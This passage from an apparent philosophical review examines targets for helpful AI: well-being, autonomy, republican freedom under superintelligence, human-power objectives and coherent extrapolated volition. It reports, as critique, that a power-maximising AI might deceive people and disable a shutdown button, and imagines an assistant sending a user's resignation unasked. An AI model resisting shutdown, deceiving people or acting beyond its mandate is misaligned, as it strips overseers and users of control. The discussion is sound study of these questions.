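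### Happy people who do wrong

People's judgements about others show a similar gap. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) gave each of 283 participants one of three pairs of short descriptions. In one pair, Simon is a wealthy plantation owner in the American South in the early 1800s who pays little attention to the harsh conditions and frequent cruelty his slaves endure. Bernard is a wealthy doctor in the same region who has cured many people. Both men are cheerful, sleep well, and have close families, busy social lives and interesting hobbies. The other pairs involved tribal warfare and a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country.

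Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each man was morally good, happy and doing well (which stood for well-being), and whether he led a good life. Kneer and Haybron expressed the difference between the good and bad characters' ratings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings spread.

| Judgement | How much lower the bad characters scored |
|---|---|
| Is happy | 0.36 |
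| Is doing well | 0.43 |
| Leads a good life | 1.02 |
| Is a morally good person | 2.03 |

Bad character lowered the average ratings for happiness and doing well, but much less than it lowered the rating for a good life. These smaller effects came from about a quarter of the participants. A large majority rated Simon and Bernard as equally happy and as doing equally well, but most of them still thought Simon's life was less good. The bad characters scored around the middle of the scale for leading a good life and near the bottom for being good people, so participants did not simply mean that Simon's life was less moral. Kneer and Haybron conclude that most people use "a good life" to mean one that goes well in everything that matters, including morality and well-being.

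Bernard's cures are also an achievement, which might partly explain why his life seemed better. But if participants thought the achievement benefited Bernard himself, they should also have rated him as doing better, and most did not. A more serious limitation is that the participants were English speakers in the United States, and other languages may have no close equivalent of "a good life". About a third of participants also gave the good and bad characters the same rating for a good life, so the phrase may sometimes just mean well-being.

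Plato and Aristotle would say that the majority are wrong about Simon, and a survey can't refute them. But the survey does suggest that an AI will usually have misunderstood a user who asks for help leading a good life if it responds by trying to raise her well-being. Such an AI could turn someone into a contented plantation owner and find nothing to correct, unless his conduct affected his own welfare.

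### Whether only welfare matters in the end

Welfarists can accept most of this, because they care about everyone's welfare. In *Well-Being from One Economist's Perspective*, a comment on Scanlon's lecture, the economist Peter Hammond suggested that many people may regard individual well-being as the fundamental human value. Much of what people value beyond their own welfare is the welfare of others, such as the stranger's recovery, the sons' happy lives, or a hot meal for the people at the soup kitchen. A welfarist can therefore say that Ana's mistake-prone assistant was right to aim at welfare but left out her father's.

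Welfarists also have an argument against adding other values, known as the levelling-down objection. Suppose a flood destroys the savings of the richer half of a village. Anyone who values equality for its own sake has to say that the flood made things better in one way, even though it harmed some people and helped no one. Welfarists can explain the appeal of equality, and of keeping promises and telling the truth, by pointing out that these usually benefit people, who then come to care about them even in the rare cases where they bring no benefit.

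The argument has some force, but not everyone finds the conclusion about the flood absurd, since something can be better in one way and much worse overall. The explanation of other values is also less convincing for some values than for others. The person compiling a dictionary of a dying dialect may expect few readers and still think the language deserves a record. A welfarist can reply that the dictionary is valuable only for what it does for its readers and compiler, but even if that is true, the compiler values it for another reason. Welfarism is a claim about what has value, so it could be correct even if many people went on valuing other things. An AI that acted on it would then have to overrule or persuade them.

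The same problem arises for those who think policymakers should maximise happiness. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010), in *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, point out that someone with this view would still want to know when people choose happiness for themselves and when a policymaker "would have to intervene". In the career scenario, the policymaker would have to intervene against the choices of more than a third of the students.

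An agent that maximised everyone's welfare would treat Ana's father better than one that maximised only Ana's. It would count his pain at night in full and might well cancel the holiday to buy the pump. But it would have no basic reason to prefer him to anyone else, so if the same money could spare two strangers the same pain, it would send Ana's savings to them.

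## Goods that depend on choosing for oneself

An AI could weigh Ana's father's comfort exactly as she does and still leave out something she values. Suppose she lies awake for a week wondering whether to leave her job to nurse him, and on Sunday night she decides to resign. On Monday she discovers that her AI assistant predicted this and sent her resignation letter on Friday. She will spend the next three years nursing him, just as she would have anyway, but she may feel that she has lost something, because she wanted to be the one who gave up the job for him.

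A person might also be relieved to have someone else choose for her. Some people who would never choose to put a parent in a nursing home are grateful when a doctor insists on it. An AI that acts for people therefore needs to know whether an outcome is worth more or less to someone when she has chosen it herself. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, prove that an observer cannot learn this from what she chooses, because of what they call the non-comparability problem. Her own options come with the guilt, pride or worry of choosing, so they are not the same things that someone else could give her.

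### Why her choices cannot reveal the difference

The main example, from the economists Kőszegi and Rabin, is Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love all of it, but she hates being responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. So she always splits the money equally, while wishing that someone else would make the decision and give her everything.

Let X be the menu of options and x the one she picks, so that U(X, x) is how well off she is when she picks x from X. In the February 2024 version of the paper, Bernheim and colleagues write the utility of someone like Norma as

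U(X, x) = u(x) − [the highest v on the menu − v(x)]

where u(x) is how much she likes the result and v(x) is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is her guilt. Suppose she likes having everything at 10 and an equal split at 6, and the equal split is 6 points more virtuous. If she takes everything, she scores 10 − 6 = 4. If she splits the money, she scores 6 − 0 = 6. But if someone simply gives her everything, the menu contains nothing more virtuous for her to feel guilty about, and she scores 10.

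Now compare her with Nora, who never feels guilty and just likes equal splits better.

| Situation | Norma | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Could choose either, splits equally | 6 | 6 |
| Could choose either, keeps everything | 4 | 4 |
| Someone else imposes an equal split | 6 | 6 |
| Someone else gives her everything | 10 | 4 |

Both women split the money, and both prefer splitting it by two points. But giving Norma all of it without asking her would leave her four points better off than her own choice does, while doing the same to Nora would leave her two points worse off.

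In general, the option a person picks from a menu X has the highest U(X, x) on that menu. Adding any number W(X) that depends only on the menu raises or lowers every option on it by the same amount, so the same option still comes top. U(X, x) and U(X, x) + W(X) therefore predict the same choices from every menu. But if someone removes an option, changing the menu from X to X′, the effects on her under the two functions differ by W(X′) − W(X), which could be any number. Nora's utility is Norma's plus a W of −6 for the menu that contains only "keep everything" and 0 for the other menus. Their choices can't reveal this difference, because that menu has only one option.

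The earlier difficulties with inferring preferences from choices arose largely because people make mistakes and choose inconsistently. This difficulty remains even if a person always chooses the available option that is best for her.

Asking Norma whether she would like someone else to decide doesn't solve the problem, because if she hands the decision to somebody who is certain to give her everything, she is still responsible for what happens to her friend. She scores 4 if she delegates and 6 if she refuses, so she refuses. An economist could assume that people feel guilty only about the last step in a series of choices, and not about choosing who decides. Bernheim and colleagues see little psychological basis for this assumption and prove that data on choices cannot test it, however many stages the choices have. An assistant that offers to make a decision for someone faces the same problem,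 because the offer gives that person another choice to feel responsible for.

### When a computer chooses

Asking people how they feel avoids this problem, but the wording of the question can then determine how much each feeling counts. Suppose Norman rates his hunger at 3 and his tiredness at 6, where higher numbers are better. If the word "happiness" makes him think mainly about food, he may report a happiness of 4. If "satisfaction" makes him think mainly about energy, he may report a satisfaction of 5.

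Bernheim and colleagues combine the two methods. They ask people to rate several feelings about each option, and use people's choices to estimate how much each feeling matters to them. They can then apply those weights to outcomes that people did not choose.

Bernheim and colleagues tried this with 2,740 online workers in 2021. In the dictator games, participants chose between a more equal and a less equal division of money with a partner, such as $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the partner. The share who chose the more equal division ranged from 32% to 83%, depending on the amounts. In other rounds, a computer imposed the same divisions. In the opt-out games, participants could take a fixed payment and leave, and the partner would not learn that sharing had been possible. After each round, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense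 of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction. The researchers converted the results into dollars. The table shows how much more the same division was worth to participants when the computer chose it.

| | Less equal division | More equal division |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not see the alternative | $1.03 | $0.37 |
| Participants saw the alternative | $0.76 | $0.17 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero, so participants who received an equal division from the computer may have gained mainly from not knowing the alternative. For the less equal divisions, most of the gain remained even when participants saw the alternative, which suggests that they were glad not to be responsible.

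They may also have been glad that their partner knew they were not responsible. In the opt-out games, participants valued leaving quietly with a sum of money $1.15 more than taking the same sum in a way their partner would learn about. But they still valued choosing to leave less than having the computer assign them the money, as Norma would. In two of the three games Bernheim and colleagues tested, an economist who relied on people's decisions to opt out would have undervalued the chance to share by about $0.90.

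The method assumes that people basically want only mental states, so it can measure how choosing feels but not whether choosing is good for someone apart from how it feels. If Ana's assistant sent the letter and then convinced her that she had sent it herself, she would report just as much pride. Anyone who would refuse Nozick's experience machine has reason to think that the method leaves something out.

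### When somebody makes it compulsory

These sums were small, so in March 2025 Bernheim and colleagues also ran three surveys about bigger decisions. Each survey had nearly 500 usable responses. In one, 58% of respondents said they avoided thinking about financial decisions because it upset them, and 38% said the same about health. In another, most thought they would do better if they spent more time planning their finances, health and careers. Nearly half of these people said they did not plan more because planning made them anxious or overwhelmed, or was too complex.

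The respondents felt very differently about help they had chosen and help that someone imposed on them, so an AI that took over such decisions might not be what they needed. One question was about raising the penalty for early withdrawals from a retirement account from 10% to 30%, to help people resist temptation. 44.0% said the higher penalty would make them better off if they chose it themselves, but only 19.3% said so if the government imposed it. Respondents also expected much more anger and irritation if the government imposed it.

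The gap may exaggerate the value of choosing. Someone who imagines signing up for a penalty probably also imagines being the kind of person who needs one, and some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of government. But these two factors seem unlikely to explain all of a 25-point difference.

The experiment and the surveys are compatible. In the experiment, a computer with no authority over anyone relieved people of an awkward decision about somebody else, whereas in the survey a government overruled people about their own savings. An AI that sends Ana's letter is more like the government. If the AI had to tell her that the hospital would not discharge her father, it might be more like the computer.

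Whether people benefit from making a hard decision themselves, rather than leaving it to an AI, therefore depends on the case. Some economists have tried to measure the value of autonomy by how much people will pay to keep control of a decision. But a person might pay because she would feel guilty about shirking the decision, even if she would have been better off with someone else in charge from the start.

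This also makes autonomy awkward to include in a list of goods. When the agent with Hooker's list gave Ana's job 6 for autonomy and nursing her father 3, the marks reflected how much freedom each life would leave her. They would be the same whether she or the assistant sent the letter. The designer could add a mark for having made the decision herself, but it might be positive or negative, and the designer could not determine which from her choices.

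### A kind master

Someone might object to an AI that could make decisions for her at will, even if it never did. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this objection to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make such an AI friendly, but Sparrow argues that even under a friendly AI we would still be like pets with a kind owner.

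His argument relies on the republican theory of freedom, which goes back to ancient Rome. A Roman slave with an indulgent master might do as he pleased all day, but only because his master let him. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in certain of the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control over it. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets the worker speak. The worker speaks only by permission, and so is not free in this respect.

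Sparrow argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate everyone. People worry about making it friendly because they expect to be unable to stop it if it isn't, so only its goodwill would protect them.

Sparrow argues that people would not be free merely because a friendly superintelligence asked what they wanted and then did it. A good government also listens to its citizens, Sparrow says, but they are free only because they can check its power and, if necessary, overthrow it. A superintelligence that listened out of kindness could stop listening. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. That supports Sparrow's argument, since citizens may be unable to check a ruler whose plans they cannot understand.

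Another possibility is to build the AI so that it could never want to act against people's interests. Sparrow accepts that this might preserve freedom, but doubts that anyone could do it, or that something with such fixed limits on its desires would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, answers the second doubt: most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and we are still agents. That reply seems right, but good intentions would not be enough to make Ana free. An AI that could only want what was best for her might still send her letter of resignation, and on Pettit's theory she is free only if she can stop it. The AI would have to be unable to override her objections, whatever its intentions.

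Luck's main reply is that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. So if Sparrow is right, it seems we should not want God to exist, and anyone who does must reject one of his premises. Some atheists would happily accept that conclusion. A believer could say that having a master is a real loss, but one worth bearing for what God provides. The believer's answer seems to work for AI too, and Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets. His argument therefore shows that living under a superintelligence involves a serious loss, however well it treats people, but not that the loss outweighs every benefit.

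Niko Kolodny, whose views Pettit discusses, thinks that the more serious evil is being ranked below another person, and that only human beings can stand in this relation to one another. If so, a superintelligence could not make anyone its inferior in this sense, but the people who controlled it could make others theirs. This version of the complaint also applies to current technology. Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media already threaten people's freedom from unaccountable power.

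A clever assistant does not necessarily dominate its user. Pettit asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he thinks this requires adequate protection, not complete protection. If Ana can easily dismiss her assistant and undo what it does, she passes this test even if it is much cleverer than she is. But she fails if she has good reason to be afraid, even if she feels no fear. A woman who lived happily under a superintelligence and never suspected how much power it had over her would still be dominated, though an AI that aimed at her subjective well-being would find nothing wrong.

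### Human power as the target

If people mind losing control of their lives, developers could make that control the AI's objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. The AI needs only a model of how the world works and of how people behave when they pursue different goals, and it does not try to learn what anyone actually wants.

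*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives much of the measure from axioms. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement. The calculation has four stages.

1. For each goal g that a person might have, the AI estimates C(g), the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it, with a reduction for delay.
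2. Her power, in bits, is I = log₂ Σ C(g)². If she could be sure of attaining whichever of eight goals she picked, she would have log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring the probabilities rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth only log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.
3. The power of everyone together is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where a higher ξ gives more weight to the people with least power. If ξ is 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1, but two people with 1 bit and 3 bits score only 0.68.
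4. The AI combines P over all future times, giving less weight to the distant future and marking down power that is uneven over time or uncertain. It then favours actions with higher totals, but does not always take the top one, in case the measure is wrong.

Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last choice between two options. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, so P = 0. If the AI takes away one person's only choice, P falls below 0 however much power it gives the other. But this protection depends on how many other people stand to gain. With three people who have 1 bit each, the AI could take away one person's last choice and raise the other two to 3 bits, and P would rise from −0.58 to −0.32. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others would require ξ to be about 20 under Heitzig and Potham's formula.

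Some of the predicted behaviour is attractive. In a small simulated world where a person was behind a locked door, a robot with this target learned in all five training runs to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it never knew where the person wanted to go. Such an AI would also avoid offering too many options, because people make more mistakes with long menus. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, it would typically ask once for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

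The version that covers everyone also avoids a fault of assistants that serve one user, which is that they can reduce other people's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to increase a single user's influence over a simulated world of walls and movable boxes. The assistants reduced a bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the set-up. A real equivalent might be a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the only good meeting room. The figures come from simple grid simulations, so they do not show how often real assistants would do this.

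But power leaves out much of what people value. It depends on how many goals a person could attain and how reliably, not on which goals they are. If the designers' list includes two flavours of jam and two careers, a choice between the flavours is worth 1 bit, the same as a choice between the careers. Norma would fare badly under this measure. Having a choice gives her 1 bit and receiving everything gives her none, so the AI would keep offering her a choice she wishes she didn't have.

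Suppose Ana could achieve 64 goals if she kept her job and 8 if she nursed her father. The job then gives her 6 bits and nursing 3. Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to follow orders, as one way of giving people power, so it would probably still send her letter if she insisted. But if she asked for advice, it would favour the job without taking her love for her father into account.

This AI could still become a master. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might mislead people about one another's behaviour if the truth would make them less able to attain their goals, and Pettit counts deception about someone's options as interference. Heitzig and Potham also expect that it would usually let people pause it, but that in most versions of their model it would disable a button that destroyed it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. Even if people had more power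 than ever before, they would no longer be able to get rid of the AI.

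## What people would want if they knew more

A thirsty woman asks her AI assistant to pass her a glass that she thinks contains water but actually contains bleach. An AI that followed her instructions to the letter would hand it over, while one that worked from a list of what is good for people would refuse because bleach is bad for her health. But the AI doesn't need a theory of welfare to refuse. It can refuse because she doesn't want to drink bleach and would say so if she knew what was in the glass.

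Philosophers use the word idealisation for replacing a person's actual wants with those she would have if she were better informed and clearer-headed. An AI could do this in four steps:

1. Build a model of how she makes decisions, accurate enough to predict that she will drink from the glass.
2. Separate what she wants for its own sake from what she believes, and correct the beliefs. The model now predicts that she will leave the glass alone and go to the tap.
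3. Work out what she would think if she also had more time to consider arguments and knew herself better.
4. Ask what this better-informed version of her would want for the actual woman, who still doesn't know about the bleach.

The third step can change much more than a belief about a glass. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to write, describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he could see a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

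The fourth step is included because well-informed people need different things from people who know less. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but if she already knew everything, she would not want to look it up.

### The ideal advisor

In 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. Rawls and Harsanyi later proposed their own versions of this idea. In 1986 Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Philosophers call such views full-information theories, or ideal advisor theories, since the better-informed self advises the actual one.

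*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer who might love proving theorems if he had learned mathematics. That doesn't make a difficult theorem good for him as he is. Railton therefore treats the mathematician he could have become as an advisor, and asks what the mathematician would want the labourer to want. Shemmer objects that the mathematician might want the wrong thing. If he wanted leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, we would conclude that he had a perverse wish to see his other self suffer. Railton can't just require the advisor to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory is supposed to define.

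In 2005, David Enoch raised a more basic doubt by asking why people's desires should be corrected at all if those desires make things good for them. As Sobel (2009) reports in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Enoch compares desires to a watch. We keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch would be right even with a flat battery. So anyone who corrects desires seems to assume that something other than desire determines what is good for people.

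Sobel replies that the correction is meant to ensure that people know what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream you like best will have you cleanse your palate between flavours, even though only your own liking makes a flavour your favourite. This is a good answer in the bleach case, but it is less convincing for greater self-control or years of extra reflection, which change more than a person's understanding of her options.

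### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed people's idealised wishes as a target for a superintelligence. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B. The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humanity is, roughly, what we would agree that we want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. Yudkowsky added the last condition because people change one another's minds, and he didn't want the AI to predict what each of them would think in isolation.

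Railton used the informed self to define a person's own good. CEV has an advantage over the earlier targets because it covers everything that people want, whether or not it benefits them. If a better-informed Ana would still want her father to be out of pain, the AI counts that wish without having to work out how far his comfort is part of her own welfare. It treats the wishes of the person compiling the dictionary of a dying dialect in the same way. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument against writing a list of principles for the AI. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI that served only the ten its programmers thought of would disregard the rest, and might keep people safe by restricting their liberty.

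CEV also takes account of what people want to want. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, when in fact he hates Steve. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

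An AI that extrapolates too far could end up serving wishes that nobody has. Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust the result:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is how much a person's wishes conflict. You might refuse a banana if you were given one, and complain if you weren't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

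When the AI looks for agreement, it considers how strongly people wish for something as well as how many do. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled wish of 60%. Yudkowsky also thinks the AI should need more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling people's lives with them. Before finishing the paper, he became unsure whether programmers should build these rules in from the start or let humanity's extrapolated wishes determine them.

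Arbital keeps the main principle of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is that an AI should act on the wishes people would share if they knew more. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, however much they learned, so the AI should prevent that. They might never agree on pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Arbital adds that CEV is far too difficult a target for the first very advanced AI.

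Humanity would probably not agree on whether Ana should resign, so this AI would leave the decision to her. An assistant that advised her would need a version of CEV for one person, which Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) call Personal CEV in a LessWrong post. They argue that an AI might have to work out CEV at least partly for individuals before it could work it out for humanity.

Personal CEV closely resembles an ideal advisor, so objections to one may apply to the other. But Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that the two have different purposes. Railton was defining what is good for a person, so his theory has to be right in every case. The AI is only trying to find out what a person values, and a method for doing that can be useful without being perfect. This also offers an answer to Enoch, because we have good reason to improve a method we use to find something out, just as we have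 good reason to charge the battery of a watch we use to tell the time.

### Sobel's objections and the parliament of selves

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss four of his objections.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that a person's outlook changes over her life, so a better-informed Ana at thirty may disagree with a better-informed Ana at sixty. It would be surprising if the better-informed Anas of every age agreed. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and combining their views requires a way to compare how strongly each Ana feels.

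Two further objections depend on assumptions about experience. Sobel thinks people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Someone who has spent twenty years as a soldier can't then find out what it is like to be a monk who has never seen violence. Sobel thinks the most plausible solution is for the advisor to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a quiet life among thousands of others may be very unlike living it, so the advisor might still misjudge it. The process might also drive the advisor insane, and any advisor who stayed sane might be too unlike Ana to speak for her.

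Finally, the advisor might decide that Ana would be better off dead. Someone used to perfect knowledge and reasoning might see an ordinary life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage. The judgement would reflect how far Ana falls short of the advisor, and her life might still be good.

Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, which start from different times in her life and develop in different ways. Some of these versions would then vote on what she should do, and they could trade votes.

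Five imagined versions of Ana vote on whether she should resign to nurse her father and whether she should sell her grandmother's piano. Three mildly prefer that she keep her job, and two badly want her to resign. Four mildly prefer to sell the piano, but the fifth, who is one of the three who favour the job, would hate to lose the piano. Without trading, Ana keeps her job by three votes to two and sells the piano by four to one. But the version who wants to keep the piano can offer to vote for resignation if the two who favour nursing vote to keep the piano. Ana then resigns and keeps the piano, each by three votes to two. All three traders get what matters most to them, and the AI never has to compare how strongly the versions feel.

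The parliament is therefore an answer to "too many voices". It also needs no amnesia, because each member lives only one life. But Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that if people really can't judge a life without living it, no member can compare hers with all the others, which is the problem that led Sobel to introduce amnesia. This might rule out the parliament as a definition of a person's good, though it may be tolerable in an AI's estimate of what she values.

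In a comment on their post, Yudkowsky questioned whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to give him heroin for that reason. He would rather the AI judged possible experiences by his present values. This works well for heroin but badly for the woman who gave up on school as a girl, because her present values partly result from never having gone.

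Muehlhauser and Williamson think the "better off dead" objection may still apply to their parliament. Yudkowsky suggests that the problem comes from people's tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. An advisor with this tendency would see Ana's life as a terrible loss compared with its own. Yudkowsky would remove the tendency, which already makes people's choices inconsistent, and give the advisor an accurate model of how life feels to Ana. That seems a good reply, although somebody would have to decide which of Ana's reactions are distortions and which reflect her values.

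A parliament also needs a rule for what happens if its members can't agree. According to Arbital, Bostrom's original version lets a randomly chosen member decide everything, and Thomas Cederborg noticed a serious flaw. Suppose that in a parliament of 100 Anas, 99 would choose a life worth +1 to her, but one has come to despise her and would choose a life worth −100. A random choice has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. The 99 would therefore prefer any deal worth more than −0.01, so the one who despises her could demand almost anything in return for not harming her. A different rule would avoid this, but the designers' choice of rule would then partly determine what Ana "really" wanted.

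Muehlhauser and Williamson mention other difficulties. If most of the lives Ana could lead would drive her mad, most members of a randomly selected parliament would be mad. If the simulations were very detailed, the members might be people to whom the AI's makers had obligations.

### Rosati's objections

Connie Rosati's main objection is that people may not care what their ideal advisor wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates this with a man who freely points out his friends' faults. His advisor must be able to empathise to understand how this feels to them. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may be unmoved to hear that an empathetic version of him would want him to stop. Norlin compares him to a woman who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

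This is a version of Railton's own complaint about alienation. According to Shemmer, Rosati adds that a person might say the advisor was not really her, and that so much new information could give the advisor traits she would find repugnant. But Rosati does not think the two must be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advisor can have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that led the person to want better information. By this test, the thirsty woman has good reason to listen because she already wanted water, while the tactless man may have no reason to.

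Rosati also argues that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, so they can't properly address questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's motives can include personal ideals. Yudkowsky's condition that we be "more the people we wished we were" also relies on such ideals.

Her other main argument is that the ideal advisor could not exist. To advise someone who must choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate both fully, but a normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either. An advisor who could change enough to appreciate both would have no settled character, and so no basis for preferring either life.

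Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments don't apply to theories based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This argument doesn't apply to the parliament either, because the parliament has no single advisor. Rosati's objection about authority is harder to answer, because every improvement to the advisor can make it less like the person it advises. Limiting the advisor's information would keep it more like that person but make it less able to correct her.

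### The order in which a person learns things

The "too many voices" problem arises even if the AI considers Ana at only one age, because she could become better informed in many ways. Suppose two copies of her learn the same facts about nursing a dying parent, but in a different order. One spends the first month with people who have done it and comes to see it as one of the most important things anyone can do. When she later reads about carers' lost pensions and bad backs, she thinks the work is worth these losses. The other reads about the losses first and concludes that this is how families trap their daughters. When she later meets the carers, she thinks they are consoling themselves. Both now know the same facts and neither has reasoned badly, but one would tell Ana to resign and the other would tell her to stay at work.

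What a person is like now, together with all the facts, does not settle what she would want in the end. Philosophers call this underdetermination. If Ana had just ten things to learn, she could learn them in 3,628,800 different orders. The facts may also permit a change without requiring it. Shemmer imagines an informed self who goes through a religious conversion that is reasonable but not required by the information. The convert now wants his actual self to convert too, but his actual self has no reason to do so.

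Yudkowsky imagines a hunter-gatherer, Fred, who has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could say what an AI's code should look like, and the different people he might become would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky also accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind, provided that they all lead to a nice place to live. But people who disagree about what makes a life good will also disagree about which places are nice to live in.

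The order also matters for humanity as a whole. A participant in the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that the more we extrapolate, the harder it becomes to find agreement, and so would establish what people jointly want now before extrapolating.

An AI could work out what a person would want after learning the facts in many different orders, and act only when nearly all of those orders gave the same answer. It would then keep the bleach away from the thirsty woman, because no order of learning would make her want to drink it. It could not advise Ana, because different orders would lead her to want different things.

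Otherwise, someone has to pick the ideal self. If the developers pick, their own idea of a wise person will determine what Ana should do. If the ideal selves vote, the result depends on which of them the AI includes. Ana could also look at several well-informed versions of herself and choose the one she most wants to be. She would know less than they do, but she couldn't pick a misinformed self, since they all have the facts. People already do something similar when they turn down a job because of the sort of person it would make them.

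Carlsmith (2021) similarly argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often here and now. If that is right, Ana has to decide who to be before the AI can work out what she would want, and that choice may be most of the decision she asked it to help with.

### Advice that nobody can check

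When the AI does reach an answer, the person may not recognise it as her own. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain the answer to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. The bleach example is at a short distance because the woman only has to smell the glass.

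Shemmer argues that an informed self should give only advice that it could justify to the actual person, or to someone she has good reason to trust. Any other advice would be an imposition. He contrasts a man who is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin with one who has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream and whose informed self prefers vanilla. A warning can be justified to the first man because he already wants to stay alive and someone can test the liquid. But no evidence about vanilla connects it to anything the second man already wants. If his informed self says that a mango would give him a delight he already knows and loves, he has a reason to try it, but nobody else can verify that the two delights are the same.

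Shemmer may be too strict, since people often take a friend's word about food. If an AI recommended fifty dishes and a person enjoyed forty-eight of them, that person would have good reason to try the next one it recommended. But Ana can't test her assistant's advice about nursing her father this way, because she can nurse him only once, and a good record on dishes is weak evidence that the advice about nursing is right.

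Checking a forecast for the whole of humanity is harder still. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Arbital suggests that a volunteer might do this in a room full of explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing that would tempt them to adjust the result. If nobody looks, an error could go unnoticed until it is too late. But a judge might also reject a good outcome, because the judge's horror could be a sign of moral progress rather than a programming error. Yudkowsky notes that in 1800 even most American abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and he is sure that something about a good future would horrify people today.

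People might find it easier to endorse the procedure than its results. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree to settle it by experiment. It acknowledges that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, or if it never reveals one. This endorsement is weak, because people would be approving an account of their good that they hadn't seen. Even if the better-informed Ana would approve of the account itself, the actual Ana might not.

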